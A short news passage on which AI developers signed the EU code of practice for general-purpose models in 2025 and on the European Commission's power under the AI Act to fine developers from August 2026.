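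OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign still have to obey the AI Act. As adopted, the act gave the European Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.
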